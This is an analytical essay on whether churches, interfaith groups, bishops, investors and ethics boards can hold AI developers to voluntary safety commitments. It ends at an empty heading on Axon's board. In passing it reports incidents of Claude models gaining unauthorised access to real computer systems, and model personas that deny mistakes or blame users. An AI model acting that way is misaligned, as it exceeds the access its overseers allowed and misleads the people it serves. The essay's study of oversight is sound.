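# Whether third-party ethics bodies can hold AI developers accountable for voluntary commitments

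## What voluntary commitments are and what holding a company to one requires

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise about its own conduct that no law required at the time. Since 2023 the developers of the most capable AI systems have made many such promises, including to let outsiders test their models, to report what their models can do and, in the extreme, to stop building a system they cannot make safe. A company that breaks such a promise has usually broken no law, so regulators and courts can do little. That leaves third-party ethics bodies to hold the company to account. These are groups outside its management that judge its conduct on moral grounds, such as churches, campaign groups and review panels.

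Churches and campaigners faced the problem of holding companies to their word long before AI, with employers in apartheid South Africa and with makers of infant formula. Whether a third-party body can do this depends partly on what power it has, and partly on whether the promise is specific enough for anyone to tell that the company broke it.

### What AI developers have promised

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to have their models red-teamed internally and externally (deliberately tested for dangerous behaviour) and to share information about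 risks. They would guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to provide ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on each significant new model, research societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read strictly, they did not apply to a new model that failed to exceed that frontier. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the White House changed the standard in September to each company's own most advanced model. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. The text has no provision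 for a breach, and nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance. Wang and colleagues also found no criteria in it for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the companies.

The next round came at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen signers of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More organisations joined by February 2025. Each signer agreed to publish a safety framework that states which dangers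 it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework must include thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. Each company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below those thresholds.

That is probably the strongest promise in any of the joint declarations. But the company sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its own safeguards suffice, with outside input "as appropriate". In the full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the section headed with a promise that companies will be "accountable" covers only internal governance. The signers also agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help check that companies follow their frameworks, so a company that answered "not at all" would have kept that commitment. The text uses the word "breached"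 only for risk thresholds and doesn't mention what happens to a company that breaks the commitments themselves. The signers' approaches "may evolve" as long as they publish their reasons.

Safety frameworks are much more specific than summit texts, but the companies that write them can also revise them. Anthropic, which calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework", first published it in September 2023 and released five versions between February and July 2026. The company publishes marked-up comparisons of recent versions, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the goals it has completed or "meaningfully modified". Even so, an outsider who wants to allege a breach must first establish which version applied at the time of the alleged breach.

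Companies can also revise their commitments to add scrutiny. In April 2026 Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects part of the company's board, to request external review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers the company selects. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a section on how the company selects reviewers and what access they get.

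The most recent joint promise is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signers six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). Four civil society organisations also signed. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements, and the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, that the signers set no shared risk limits, and that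 the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked enforcement power. The declaration has no penalty clause or complaints procedure.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Much later work starts from this definition. A standard example is a minister appearing before a parliamentary committee. If the forum can't ask questions, the actor is only disclosing information. A forum that can question and judge is still only a commentator if the actor faces no possible consequences.

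For Bovens, the obligation to explain can be informal or even self-imposed, and bad publicity can count as a consequence. So a company could in principle become accountable through a promise it chose to make. He was warier about treating interest groups and the general public as forums, since many of them have no way to impose consequences.

This definition suggests four tests for any outside body. The first is who chose it. Bovens's definition does not mention appointment, but a forum that the company picks, pays and can dissolve has an obvious reason to go easy on it. The second is what the body could see, since the duty to explain and the right to question are worth little if the company selects the evidence. The third is what it could publish, because a judgement delivered in confidence is only advice and blame needs an audience. The fourth is what happened when the company broke a promise,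 because a power that exists on paper may never be used.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applied Bovens's conditions to six ways of governing AI and rated the accountability of developers' voluntary commitments "failing", the lowest of four grades. American regulation of medical AI devices earned "strong". The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models only with developers' cooperation, earned "adequate". Rost's reasons for the low grade are that outsiders learn only what developers choose to disclose, that developers don't have to justify safety decisions to any forum, and that nobody can impose consequences.

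These are one analyst's ratings, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses. The grade also depends partly on Rost's standard, which requires an independent forum that can demand an answer and has a record of enforcement. A scheme that companies may leave at will can hardly provide one. Under Bovens's looser terms, whether informal pressure ever achieves the same result is an open question. Anthropic's arrangement for external review, which dates from the same month as Rost's paper, may justify a less harsh rating on information for that company. But the company selects the reviewers and a trust within its own structure approves them, so the arrangement is still some way from an independent forum.

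Accountability can be legal or moral. Legal accountability runs through a court or regulator that can impose a penalty against the company's will. Moral accountability relies only on blame, lost trust and withdrawn support, as when a church sells its shares, a researcher resigns or a customer goes elsewhere. It covers more conduct than the law does, because people can blame a company for lawful acts, but a company can more easily wait for it to pass. The boundary between the two moves over time. California's SB 53, as Rost notes, introduced the first mandatory incident reporting for frontier models, though it gives nobody authority over their release.

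### Who may demand that a promise be kept

Standing is the right to demand that a promise be kept, or to blame whoever breaks it. The person who receives an ordinary promise has standing, and may also release the promiser from it. When a company makes a promise to "the public", it is hard to tell who has standing. If the companies made the White House commitments to the Biden administration, the party entitled to insist on them left office in January 2025. If they made the commitments to the public, everyone has standing, but no particular person or body is responsible for acting on it.

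The American philosopher Stephen Darwall argued in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) that having a moral obligation means being answerable to others who have the authority to demand that it be met. In later work he distinguished two kinds of authority. A person who has been wronged has an individual authority to demand what they are owed, to waive it, or to seek amends. Every member of the moral community also has a representative authority to hold wrongdoers responsible, whether or not the wrong affected them.

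On this account, a church can blame an AI developer for breaking a public promise without being invited to do so, but it cannot release the developer from that promise, as a promisee could. Nor can a campaign group accept a weaker promise on the public's behalf, so a company that rewrites its framework is not released from its earlier promise by having consulted such groups.

Many philosophers think critics can lose their standing to blame others. R. Jay Wallace has written about hypocrites, who blame others for what they do themselves, and G. A. Cohen about accomplices, who took part in the wrong they criticise. Critics may also be meddlers, who blame others for things that were never their business. The charge of meddling seems weak against anyone who questions AI developers, because their technology has such wide effects. Complicity is a more serious charge against a panel that takes the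 company's money or an organisation that helped write the commitment.

The four civil society signers of the Paris Call (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri) seem to have a stronger right to ask whether the companies kept their commitments because they signed alongside them, but a critic could equally hold them partly responsible for weak wording. Macalester Bell, another philosopher, rejects the idea that such faults cancel the right to blame. Even if she is wrong, proof of a broken promise is equally good from a compromised source. The larger difficulty is that the right to demand an answer, which Darwall thinks everyone has, does not ensure that a company gives one. A forum in Bovens's sense still has to be set up.

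### Kinds of outside body

Outside bodies differ mostly in how they gained their position. The rows below show roughly the usual pattern, and an organisation can move from one row to another.

| Kind of body | Who chooses it | What it sees | What it can publish | What it can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited adviser | The company | What the company shows it | Little without consent | Object in private, or leave |
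| Appointed panel | The company, under written terms | Internal material within those terms | Whatever the terms allow | Criticise, or resign in public |
| Uninvited watchdog | Itself | Public documents and leaks | Anything lawful | Campaign, or grade the company |
| Certifier | Usually the company, which pays for a check against a standard | Whatever the standard covers | Often only a pass or a fail | Withdraw the certificate |
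| Investor | Itself, by buying shares | Company filings and answers at meetings | Anything it did not learn in confidence | Vote, file a resolution, or sell |

People who are independent of a company tend to lack access to its inside information, because the company controls that information and has little reason to share it with people it did not choose. Investors can get access by buying shares, but a company whose shares do not trade publicly can choose its investors too.

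### A worked example: testing "where appropriate"

In the Paris Call, developers of frontier models commit to supporting evaluation by "qualified independent evaluators". The commitment applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

The commitment has gaps on all four tests. It gives nobody the task of choosing the evaluators or deciding who is qualified, so by default the company chooses. The evaluators' access depends on the word "support", which could mean weeks of deep access to an unreleased model or little more than an ordinary customer account. The signers agree to release the "non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format, but the commitment leaves open who decides what is sensitive and whether "our" includes an outsider's work. It sets no consequences for a breach.

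Suppose a signer releases a powerful model that no outsider has tested. A critic would have to show that testing was appropriate and proportionate. The company can reply that it judged the risk to be low. If it has never used outside evaluators, it can add that its decision was consistent with existing practice, so its past conduct becomes the standard for judging whether it kept its promise. It is hard to think of an event that would clearly breach such a promise. Without the qualifying phrases, the promise would be crude, but a critic could check it by finding out whether an independent evaluator had tested the model.

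Some hedging is defensible, because not every minor update needs an outside examination, and a company that makes video avatars does not pose the same dangers as one that trains the largest general models. But a stated threshold would account for these differences and still let a third party check whether the company kept its commitment.

The declaration also contains a firmer sentence, in which all the signers commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards and to independent third-party evaluation, without the qualifier "where appropriate". But those standards are the ones that competent national authorities have "established or recognized", so signers have nothing to comply with where an authority has set none. The home government of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did not sign the declaration.

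Firm wording is not enough to hold a company to a commitment either. The developers promise, without such qualification, to build mechanisms that can shut down the models under their control, including during training and internal use. An outsider with no access to the company cannot tell whether those mechanisms exist or work.

Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify both its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. For example, a company might promise to give an outside evaluator it did not choose four weeks to test each model above a stated capability level, and to let the evaluator publish a report the day the model is released. A church with no technical staff could then check whether the report had been published.

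## The Vatican, interfaith groups and the AI companies

The Catholic Church looks well placed to hold AI companies to their voluntary commitments. It has more than a billion members, doesn't depend on the industry's money, and has leaders who are used to telling powerful people that they are doing wrong. Its officials and scholars have also been talking to technology executives for about ten years, though mostly about how AI ought to behave and much less about whether the companies do what they promised.

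The Vatican's contacts with technology leaders go back to about 2016, according to Religion News Service's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate*. Church officials began a series of conversations in Rome, known as the Minerva Dialogues, with technology leaders including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had private audiences with Pope Francis. Bishop Paul Tighe, a Vatican culture official, spoke at technology conferences and visited Santa Clara University, a Jesuit school in Silicon Valley.

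### The Rome Call for AI Ethics

In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that works mainly on bioethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed with it. Under the Call's six principles, AI systems should be explainable, inclusive, impartial, reliable, and secure enough to protect privacy, and the people who design and deploy them should act responsibly. The signers also committed to promoting what they called "algor-ethics", which means considering ethics from the start of an algorithm's development. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and Cisco in 2024.

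The companies came to sign a text that the Church had sponsored, an advantage few outside bodies get. But the Call gives the Church no role after they sign. Signers have no duty to report, nobody may inspect their products, and there is no procedure for hearing complaints or expelling a company. The Call includes a "duty of explanation", but it covers only the criteria and purposes of algorithms. A bank's supplier could meet it by explaining how a credit-scoring model works, without accounting to anyone for whether it had kept the other principles.

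It is hard to find a signatory that changed its conduct because of the Call. The best candidate is facial recognition, which the Call singles out as a technology that needs regulation. In June 2020, four months after both companies signed the Call, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law governed its use. Those decisions fit the Call's text, but the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd explain their timing better. Both companies acted during the protests, and IBM's chief executive announced its decision in a letter to Congress about racial justice.

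### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

Anthropic initiated the contact. In October 2025 Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, received an email introducing him to Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who leads research on what happens inside AI models. Olah is an atheist, but he was "looking for Catholic voices". Camosy brought in Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, who visited the company in December with Brendan McGuire, a priest who has written about AI. A one-day meeting followed in January, and several longer ones came later.

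About 15 religious thinkers attended a meeting in late March, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*. (Religion News Service reports that about 15 Christian leaders met in April, which may be the same meeting.) People from Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox backgrounds attended a meeting in late April.

Anthropic mainly wanted help with the character of its model, Claude. Attendees told Scientific American that the March meeting was meant to refine Claude's "constitution", the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. In one part of that training, Claude criticises its own answers against the principles and revises them. Green believes the company had realised it could not write a rule for every case, so it was trying to give the model a general disposition to behave well.

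The group discussed the problem that Claude can take on several "personas", including bad ones that may deny having made a mistake or blame the user for it. Green suggested that this came partly from the training data, because people on the internet rarely forgive each other and a model trained on their writing may not learn that forgiveness is possible. Some of the faith leaders proposed offering Claude something like the Catholic sacrament of confession. Participants at other meetings discussed questions including whether Claude has moral status, how much human labour AI should replace, and what part AI should play in war.

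These are serious questions, and a theologian may well have more to offer on them than an engineer. But Anthropic was asking the attendees what standard Claude ought to meet, and holding the company accountable would require someone to ask whether it had met a standard it had already announced. Green, Camosy and Greg Cootsona, who also attended and directs the advisory organisation AI and Faith, describe no session on the Responsible Scaling Policy, outside testing or the commitments Anthropic made to the White House.

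The constitution could still become useful for holding Anthropic to account. Because it is public and anyone can talk to Claude, an outsider can compare the model's behaviour with the text, which is much easier than finding out whether a shutdown mechanism works. A panel of religious scholars could repeat the comparison for each new model and publish the results, and it would need little access. But a bad answer from Claude would not prove a breach by Anthropic, which can say that it tried to train the model properly and partly failed. The panel could say that Anthropic had broken its word only if the company had promised a result, or at least a maximum failure rate.

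Of the four tests, the meetings do best on access, but the result is mixed. Anthropic chose the participants. Cootsona's invitation came by email, and Green's came through a friend of a friend after the company asked for names. Green says the group had an unusual level of access to the programmers who work on Claude. The visitors could therefore ask questions, which is part of what a forum in Bovens's sense needs. But talking to staff is not the same as seeing records, and the company decided which staff they met and which subjects they discussed.

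The participants have been fairly free to talk. Green told reporters about the bad personas and said that some sessions were "a little bit more awkward" than others. But almost everything the public knows about the meetings comes from such interviews. Anthropic explained itself privately to the people it invited, but it declined to comment to Religion News Service and did not respond to Scientific American's request for an interview.

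Green told Scientific American that everyone at the session he attended was keen to listen, but that it was unclear how anyone would use what they heard. He thought Anthropic might try religiously informed techniques and keep the ones that improved the model's behaviour. The clearest sign of follow-up is the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which lists Green, McGuire and Tighe among its outside commenters. The list doesn't show what they said or whether the company changed anything in response. Anthropic could make both clear by publishing the comments with its replies, as regulators often do after a consultation.

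### The Faith-AI Covenant

At the end of April 2026, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies met leaders of several religions in New York for the first roundtable of the Faith-AI Covenant. The purpose was to discuss how to build morality and ethics into AI, according to an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva group, organised the roundtable and planned others in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. The group was founded in 2018 and works with religious leaders on extremism, human trafficking and child protection, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*.

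This arrangement is more independent than Anthropic's own meetings because it has an outside organiser, so no single company can choose all the guests or end the project. But the organisers are not fully independent of the industry. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* reports that the Alliance's partner in the project is Baroness Joanna Shields, the chief executive of the technology firm Precognition.

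The organisers hope to produce a set of ethical principles, but the Rome Call already had six, and the participating companies had made dozens of more detailed promises elsewhere. A group that can bring together rival developers and several religions might do more good by asking each company, at every roundtable, what it had done since the last one about a promise it had already made. In Jewish and Christian tradition, a covenant binds both parties, and breaking it has consequences. The organisers have yet to settle the terms that will determine whether this covenant works the same way.

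### The encyclical and Olah's request

Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, a letter of about 40,000 words setting out teaching for the whole Church, on 25 May 2026. He places it in the tradition of *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 letter on industrial labour with which Leo XIII began modern Catholic social teaching.

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) starts his argument about accountability from the question of who holds power. He writes that it was once largely up to the state to guide innovation, but that private, often transnational companies with more resources than many governments now drive it. He says this makes their power harder to understand and to direct toward the common good. He calls for adequate regulation, but adds that the issue "is not limited to regulation", because people must also ask who has this power and how they use it. He wants AI "disarmed", which Scientific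 American explains as giving up the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", not rejecting the technology.

Leo contrasts two building projects from the Bible. The builders of Babel had one language, one technology and one direction, and their project ended in confusion. Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem, first inspected the damage. He then called the families together, gave each a section of wall to repair and listened to their concerns. Oversight on this model involves much more than consultation, because the families had their own work to do and some say in how it went. A company falls short of it if it invites believers to comment on a text and then decides alone what to do with the comments.

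The encyclical also discusses subsidiarity, an established principle of Catholic social teaching. Under this principle, a larger body should help smaller ones where they need it, but should not take over what they can do for themselves. This seems to count against letting a few developers decide for everyone how AI behaves in schools, hospitals and workplaces, and also against handing every such decision to one distant regulator.

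Alignment, in the technical sense of getting an AI system to act as its developers intend, would not resolve this concern about power. Even if Claude followed its constitution in every case, Anthropic would still have written the document, chosen whom to consult about it and kept the right to change it. Advice from theologians might make the text wiser, but it would not give the people affected by the constitution any way to object to it.

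Olah spoke at the launch and agreed with much of this. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, Olah (2026) said that every leading AI lab, including Anthropic, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He named the need to stay commercially viable and at the research frontier, geopolitics, and pride and ambition. He said these pressures will always influence people in the labs, however sincere they are. He therefore asked for informed critics who would tell the labs when they were failing, and for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

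The speech, by a founder of one of the companies, makes about as strong a case for outside scrutiny as anything the industry's critics have produced. If good intentions inside the labs cannot be relied on, a commitment that only the company checks is not worth much. Wagman (2026), writing for a Harvard Kennedy School audience, discussed the speech alongside remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk" and has said that AI leaders, including him, should not be the ones deciding the technology's future.

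Olah asked broadly for critics but put only three questions to the Church: how to share the gains of AI with the world's poor, what human flourishing would look like when AI models are widespread, and what kind of thing the models are. He said his own team keeps finding internal states in the models that function like joy, fear or grief, and that he doesn't know what this means. None of the three questions concerns whether Anthropic has kept a promise. He also didn't offer the critics any documents, a right to publish or a promise to reply, though a speech at a papal ceremony would be an unusual place to set such terms.

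Olah and Leo also differ on the role of outsiders. Olah wants them to speak and hopes the labs will listen, although he includes governments among those who should "push events in a better direction". Leo asks who should have the power to decide. Even when a critic is completely free of the industry's incentives, the decision can still rest with people who, by Olah's account, are subject to them.

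Anthropic has turned to technical organisations when it wanted a particular failure examined. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to its website, it planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. That is sensible, since reconstructing a computer intrusion takes technical expertise that bishops lack. Informed moral critics, including bishops, can still ask whether the review took place, whether METR could publish it and what the company changed afterwards, and bad answers would hurt the company.

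### The American bishops

On 16 September 2026 the board of the US Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) met representatives of technology firms and AI specialists, according to the conference's own statement, *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The bishops hoped that such talks would show how the Church could contribute to the "moral foundation of AI models". They also discussed what companies could do to prevent misuse and guarantee human oversight, which was closer to the companies' own conduct than most of the discussion at Anthropic. But the statement doesn't name the firms or record any commitment by them, so nobody could use it later to show that a company had broken a promise to the bishops.

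That day the board created a task force on AI and human dignity under Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, whose diocese lies in Silicon Valley. Within hours of meeting the companies, more than a dozen bishops also went to Congress to ask for safety rules and for laws to protect children online. This suggests that they did not regard dialogue with industry as a substitute for law.

The task force reported to the full conference in November. According to Catholic World Report's *U.S. bishops hear update on Church's efforts to address AI* (2026), it plans to educate bishops about AI, work with Catholic universities on teaching, and press for public safeguards. Associated Press' *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026) adds that the task force will monitor AI's effects on work and hopes to become a clearinghouse for good practice. The announced plans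 do not include monitoring whether companies honour their safety commitments.

A lack of expertise may be part of the reason. Cantú said in a video that people are right to think bishops don't know much about technology, though "we're learning quickly", and he asked his colleagues how they were to separate fact from hyperbole. One of the task force's three academic consultants is Camosy, who also put Anthropic in touch with Green and attended at least one of the company's meetings. The Church's advice on AI companies therefore comes partly from someone whom one of those companies sought out. This isn't improper, and few people know both theology and AI, but the conference could address it by publishing its consultants' dealings with the industry.

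The bishops did adopt one measure that carries a consequence. *US bishops revamp their investment guidelines to address AI, private prisons, crypto* (Christian, 2026) reports that they revised their investment guidelines on 18 November by 217 votes to none, with one abstention. The conference will no longer invest in companies making AI technologies that "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". It will also encourage companies to protect children from online exploitation and to support workers displaced by automation.

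The conference chose the standard itself, can publish its reasons and can sell its shares without asking anyone. But "dignity" is a broad term, and two honest investors could disagree about whether a given chatbot or military contract fails to safeguard it. The rule also doesn't refer to a company's own commitments, and the threat of selling means little to a developer in which the conference owns no shares.

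More specific demands may have worked better. Christian Brothers Investment Services, a Catholic investment firm, filed shareholder resolutions on child safety at Verizon and AT&T and later joined others at Meta and Alphabet. According to CBIS (2026), this work led to stronger detection tools, more safety features in messaging and limits on how strangers can contact minors on some platforms. Parents could check some of these changes. But CBIS is describing its own success, and the companies were also facing lawsuits, new laws and angry parents over child safety. The resolutions probably helped, though it is hard to say how much. They also concerned social platforms and phone networks, so we can't infer from them whether a developer would change how it tests a frontier model because Catholic shareholders asked.

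### Catholic scholars and the Pentagon dispute

Religious thinkers once publicly supported a limit that an AI company had set for itself. Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for autonomous weaponry or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Defense Department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. No law required Anthropic to refuse. In March 2026 Camosy led a group of Catholic moral theologians and ethicists in filing an amicus brief, a court submission from people who are not parties to the case. They argued that the Church's moral vision supported Anthropic's position.

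Accountability can include support for keeping a promise as well as blame for breaking one, because a company deciding whether to keep an expensive promise will consider who would stand by it. Anthropic faced pressure from one of the most powerful customers in the world. Public support from people with no stake in its revenue made it slightly easier for the company to hold out, and would have made it more embarrassing to give in later.

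The brief is weaker evidence of institutional backing because its signers were scholars, who do not speak for the Holy See or the American bishops. The bishops' September statement on AI does not mention the dispute or any company. The scholars could only offer an argument to the court, which had the power to act on the designation.

The signers were also defending what Anthropic refused to do, which is not quite the same as defending its promise. They probably would not have filed a brief supporting the company if it had promised to build autonomous weapons and then done so. Religious bodies judge conduct by their own standards, so they care whether a company keeps a promise mainly when they approve of what it promised.

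Holding a moral standard that doesn't depend on a company's policy can be an advantage. A watchdog that relies only on the latest version of a company's framework has less to complain about each time the company weakens it. A theologian who thinks mass surveillance is wrong will still think so if the company deletes the clause that forbids it. The theologian could no longer accuse the company of breaking its current policy, but could still make the moral objection and point out that the company used to agree. This works only if critics are willing to oppose a company they have supported. Camosy's group has not yet had to show whether it would.

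### Whether the meetings are ethics washing

Some critics suspect that AI companies appear with religious leaders in the hope that customers will overlook other things, a practice that Religion News Service reports is called "pope washing". In Anthropic's case, those things include its work with American defence and intelligence agencies, the reported use of its technology in strikes on Iran, and a $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of training on pirated books. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the industry, compared the partnership to having the Sackler family, whose company made the painkiller OxyContin, discuss the opioid crisis. That comparison comes from PulseAugur's *Timnit Gebru criticizes Anthropic's Vatican partnership*, a machine-written digest of press coverage, so her full argument may be more careful.

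The comparison is unfair in one way, because it is hard to reconcile the aim of avoiding regulation with Anthropic's public support for it and the company's $20 million gift to a political group that backs candidates who favour it. David Sacks, then President Trump's lead adviser on AI, saw that support differently, accusing the company of using fear to capture the regulators. But a company can support regulation and still gain prestige from a papal ceremony. Gebru's point that the maker of a dangerous product is badly placed to lead the discussion of its dangers also does not depend on the company's motives.

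Green rejects the charge. "It's not ethics washing," he told Scientific American. "It's sincere, from what I can tell." He added that religious thinkers would quickly notice insincerity and that the company would struggle to recover from the backlash. His testimony deserves weight because, unlike most of the critics, he spent days with the people concerned.

But it answers only part of the objection. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubts it makes sense to ask whether executives mean what they say. She would rather ask whether their actions are ethical and what their business model encourages. Olah's speech supports her, since he told the Pope's audience that incentives influence even sincere people. A sincere company could hold these meetings, improve its reputation and then do what it would have done anyway.

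Green's own experience also gives reason to doubt his prediction of a backlash. Around 2018, when scandals at Facebook had made ethics fashionable in Silicon Valley, he and his colleagues at Santa Clara worked with Google and other companies on ethics materials. The work did not always seem to make a difference. Some of the companies, he told Religion News Service, later had "trouble with ethics", and he still cannot talk about the work he did with them. An adviser who is not allowed to name a company can't contribute much to a backlash against it. For the threat of a backlash to be real, participants would need to get the right to speak publicly in writing before the first meeting.

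Invited critics face a subtler pressure, even if they take no money. Green now knows the co-founder of a major AI company personally, which Religion News Service calls no small feat for an ethicist at a religious college. Camosy thought Olah's presence at the launch would give the encyclical credibility in Silicon Valley. Both men have reasons to want the relationship to last, and a harsh public judgement could end it. This does not show that either has held back, but access, like pay, can expose critics to the incentives Olah wants them to be free of.

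Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, was more divided. He welcomed Anthropic's interest in ethics and said people should celebrate that it does things other companies don't. But he worried that Olah's appearance beside the Pope might seem to endorse the idea that superintelligent AI is acceptable so long as its makers can understand its thinking, when nobody yet knows how to control such systems. Leo cannot fully prevent that inference by what he writes, because a photograph reaches many more people than a 40,000-word text. The Church's example alone cannot show whether taking part in such events generally makes self-regulation look better than it is.

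Another objection is to Anthropic's use of religion. The anthropologist Webb Keane argued in *Ethical Life* (2016) that people's ethics grow out of their dealings with one another and cannot be reduced to a set of principles. If he is right, a company that draws on religious traditions for guidance on a model's character may end up with the parts that matter least. Catholic confession, for example, involves a penitent who is sorry, a priest with authority to absolve and a community to return to. "Something like" confession for a chatbot may have none of these, leaving roughly an instruction that the model may admit mistakes without fear.

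That instruction might still be useful, because users are better off if a model stops blaming them for its own errors, regardless of what a theologian would call the technique. Green could also reply that the company was moving from lists of rules toward character, which is closer to how religious traditions form people. Keane's point is stronger against the idea that Anthropic has consulted "religion" by talking to some scholars. Part of what a religious community knows about right and wrong lies in how its members treat each other and correct each other's faults. A company gets little of that if it takes the ideas without the people who would do the correcting.

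Véliz also worries that religious language in Silicon Valley encourages tribal loyalty and makes it easier for leaders to inspire obedience. The Catholic scholars she might have in mind have mostly argued about labour, war and forgiveness in terms an atheist such as Olah could follow. The danger seems greater inside the companies, where staff who believe they are on a moral mission may find it harder to tell a colleague that the firm has broken a promise.

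### The Church's own standing

The Catholic Church invites questions about its own accountability when it demands accountability from others. In 2018 a Pennsylvania grand jury found credible abuse allegations against about 300 priests, identified more than a thousand child victims over about seventy years, and concluded that church leaders had covered up much of the abuse. This record matters more for Olah's purposes than it would with most critics, because a "moral voice" offers judgement more than evidence, and people weigh a judgement, unlike proof of a broken promise, partly by who delivers it.

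The American bishops have tried to govern themselves by public commitment. In 2002, after newspapers exposed the cover-up of abuse in Boston, they adopted the Charter for the Protection of Children and Young People. They appointed a National Review Board of lay Catholics to oversee it and hired outside auditors to examine the dioceses. The board's first chairman, the former Oklahoma governor Frank Keating, resigned in 2003 after saying that bishops who hid names and resisted subpoenas were acting like the Mafia. The Diocese of Lincoln, Nebraska, refused the audits for about a decade, and the bishops' conference could not compel it to take part.

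This history could help the bishops question AI companies about their safeguards. They know from the inside how an institution controls the files, picks its overseers and waits for attention to move on, which is much of what a questioner needs to know. A company could cite the same history to tell the bishops to mind their own affairs, but that would not improve how well it keeps its promises.

Leo XIV seems aware of the problem. He closes the encyclical's chapter on the principles of social teaching with "An examen for the Church". An examen is a review of one's own conduct before God, a practice familiar from Jesuit spirituality. Its inclusion partly answers the charge of hypocrisy. Hypocrites are objectionable because they exempt themselves from the standard they apply to others, and a critic who admits his own institution's faults has at least stopped doing that. But an examen is self-assessment,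 with the same limits as a company's review of its own safety framework, and survivors of abuse got most of their answers from journalists, grand juries and civil courts.

A more current difficulty is that at least six funds that market themselves as Catholic hold shares in Palantir, according to Pan (2026), in *Catholic funds hold millions in military AI firms*, an opinion article in the *National Catholic Reporter*. Palantir, which joined the White House commitments in 2023, advertises an "AI-powered kill chain" on its Gotham platform. The funds are not the bishops' conference, and some Catholics would defend military AI as part of a just defence. Still, when a Catholic investor talks to a company about human dignity, the company may reasonably ask what else that investor owns. The bishops' new guidelines don't settle the matter because they are voluntary, so a diocese or other Catholic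 organisation that keeps its Palantir shares has broken no rule.

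## Axon's AI ethics board

In 2018 Axon, the American company that makes the Taser stun gun, set up an AI ethics board of outsiders. It made the board written promises, including one to consult it on products that raised ethical concerns. Axon is also the country's largest maker of police body cameras, so the board's advice could affect many people. The arrangement worked fairly well for about four years. Then Axon announced a Taser-armed drone for schools over the board's protests, and most of the members resigned.

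### How the board worked

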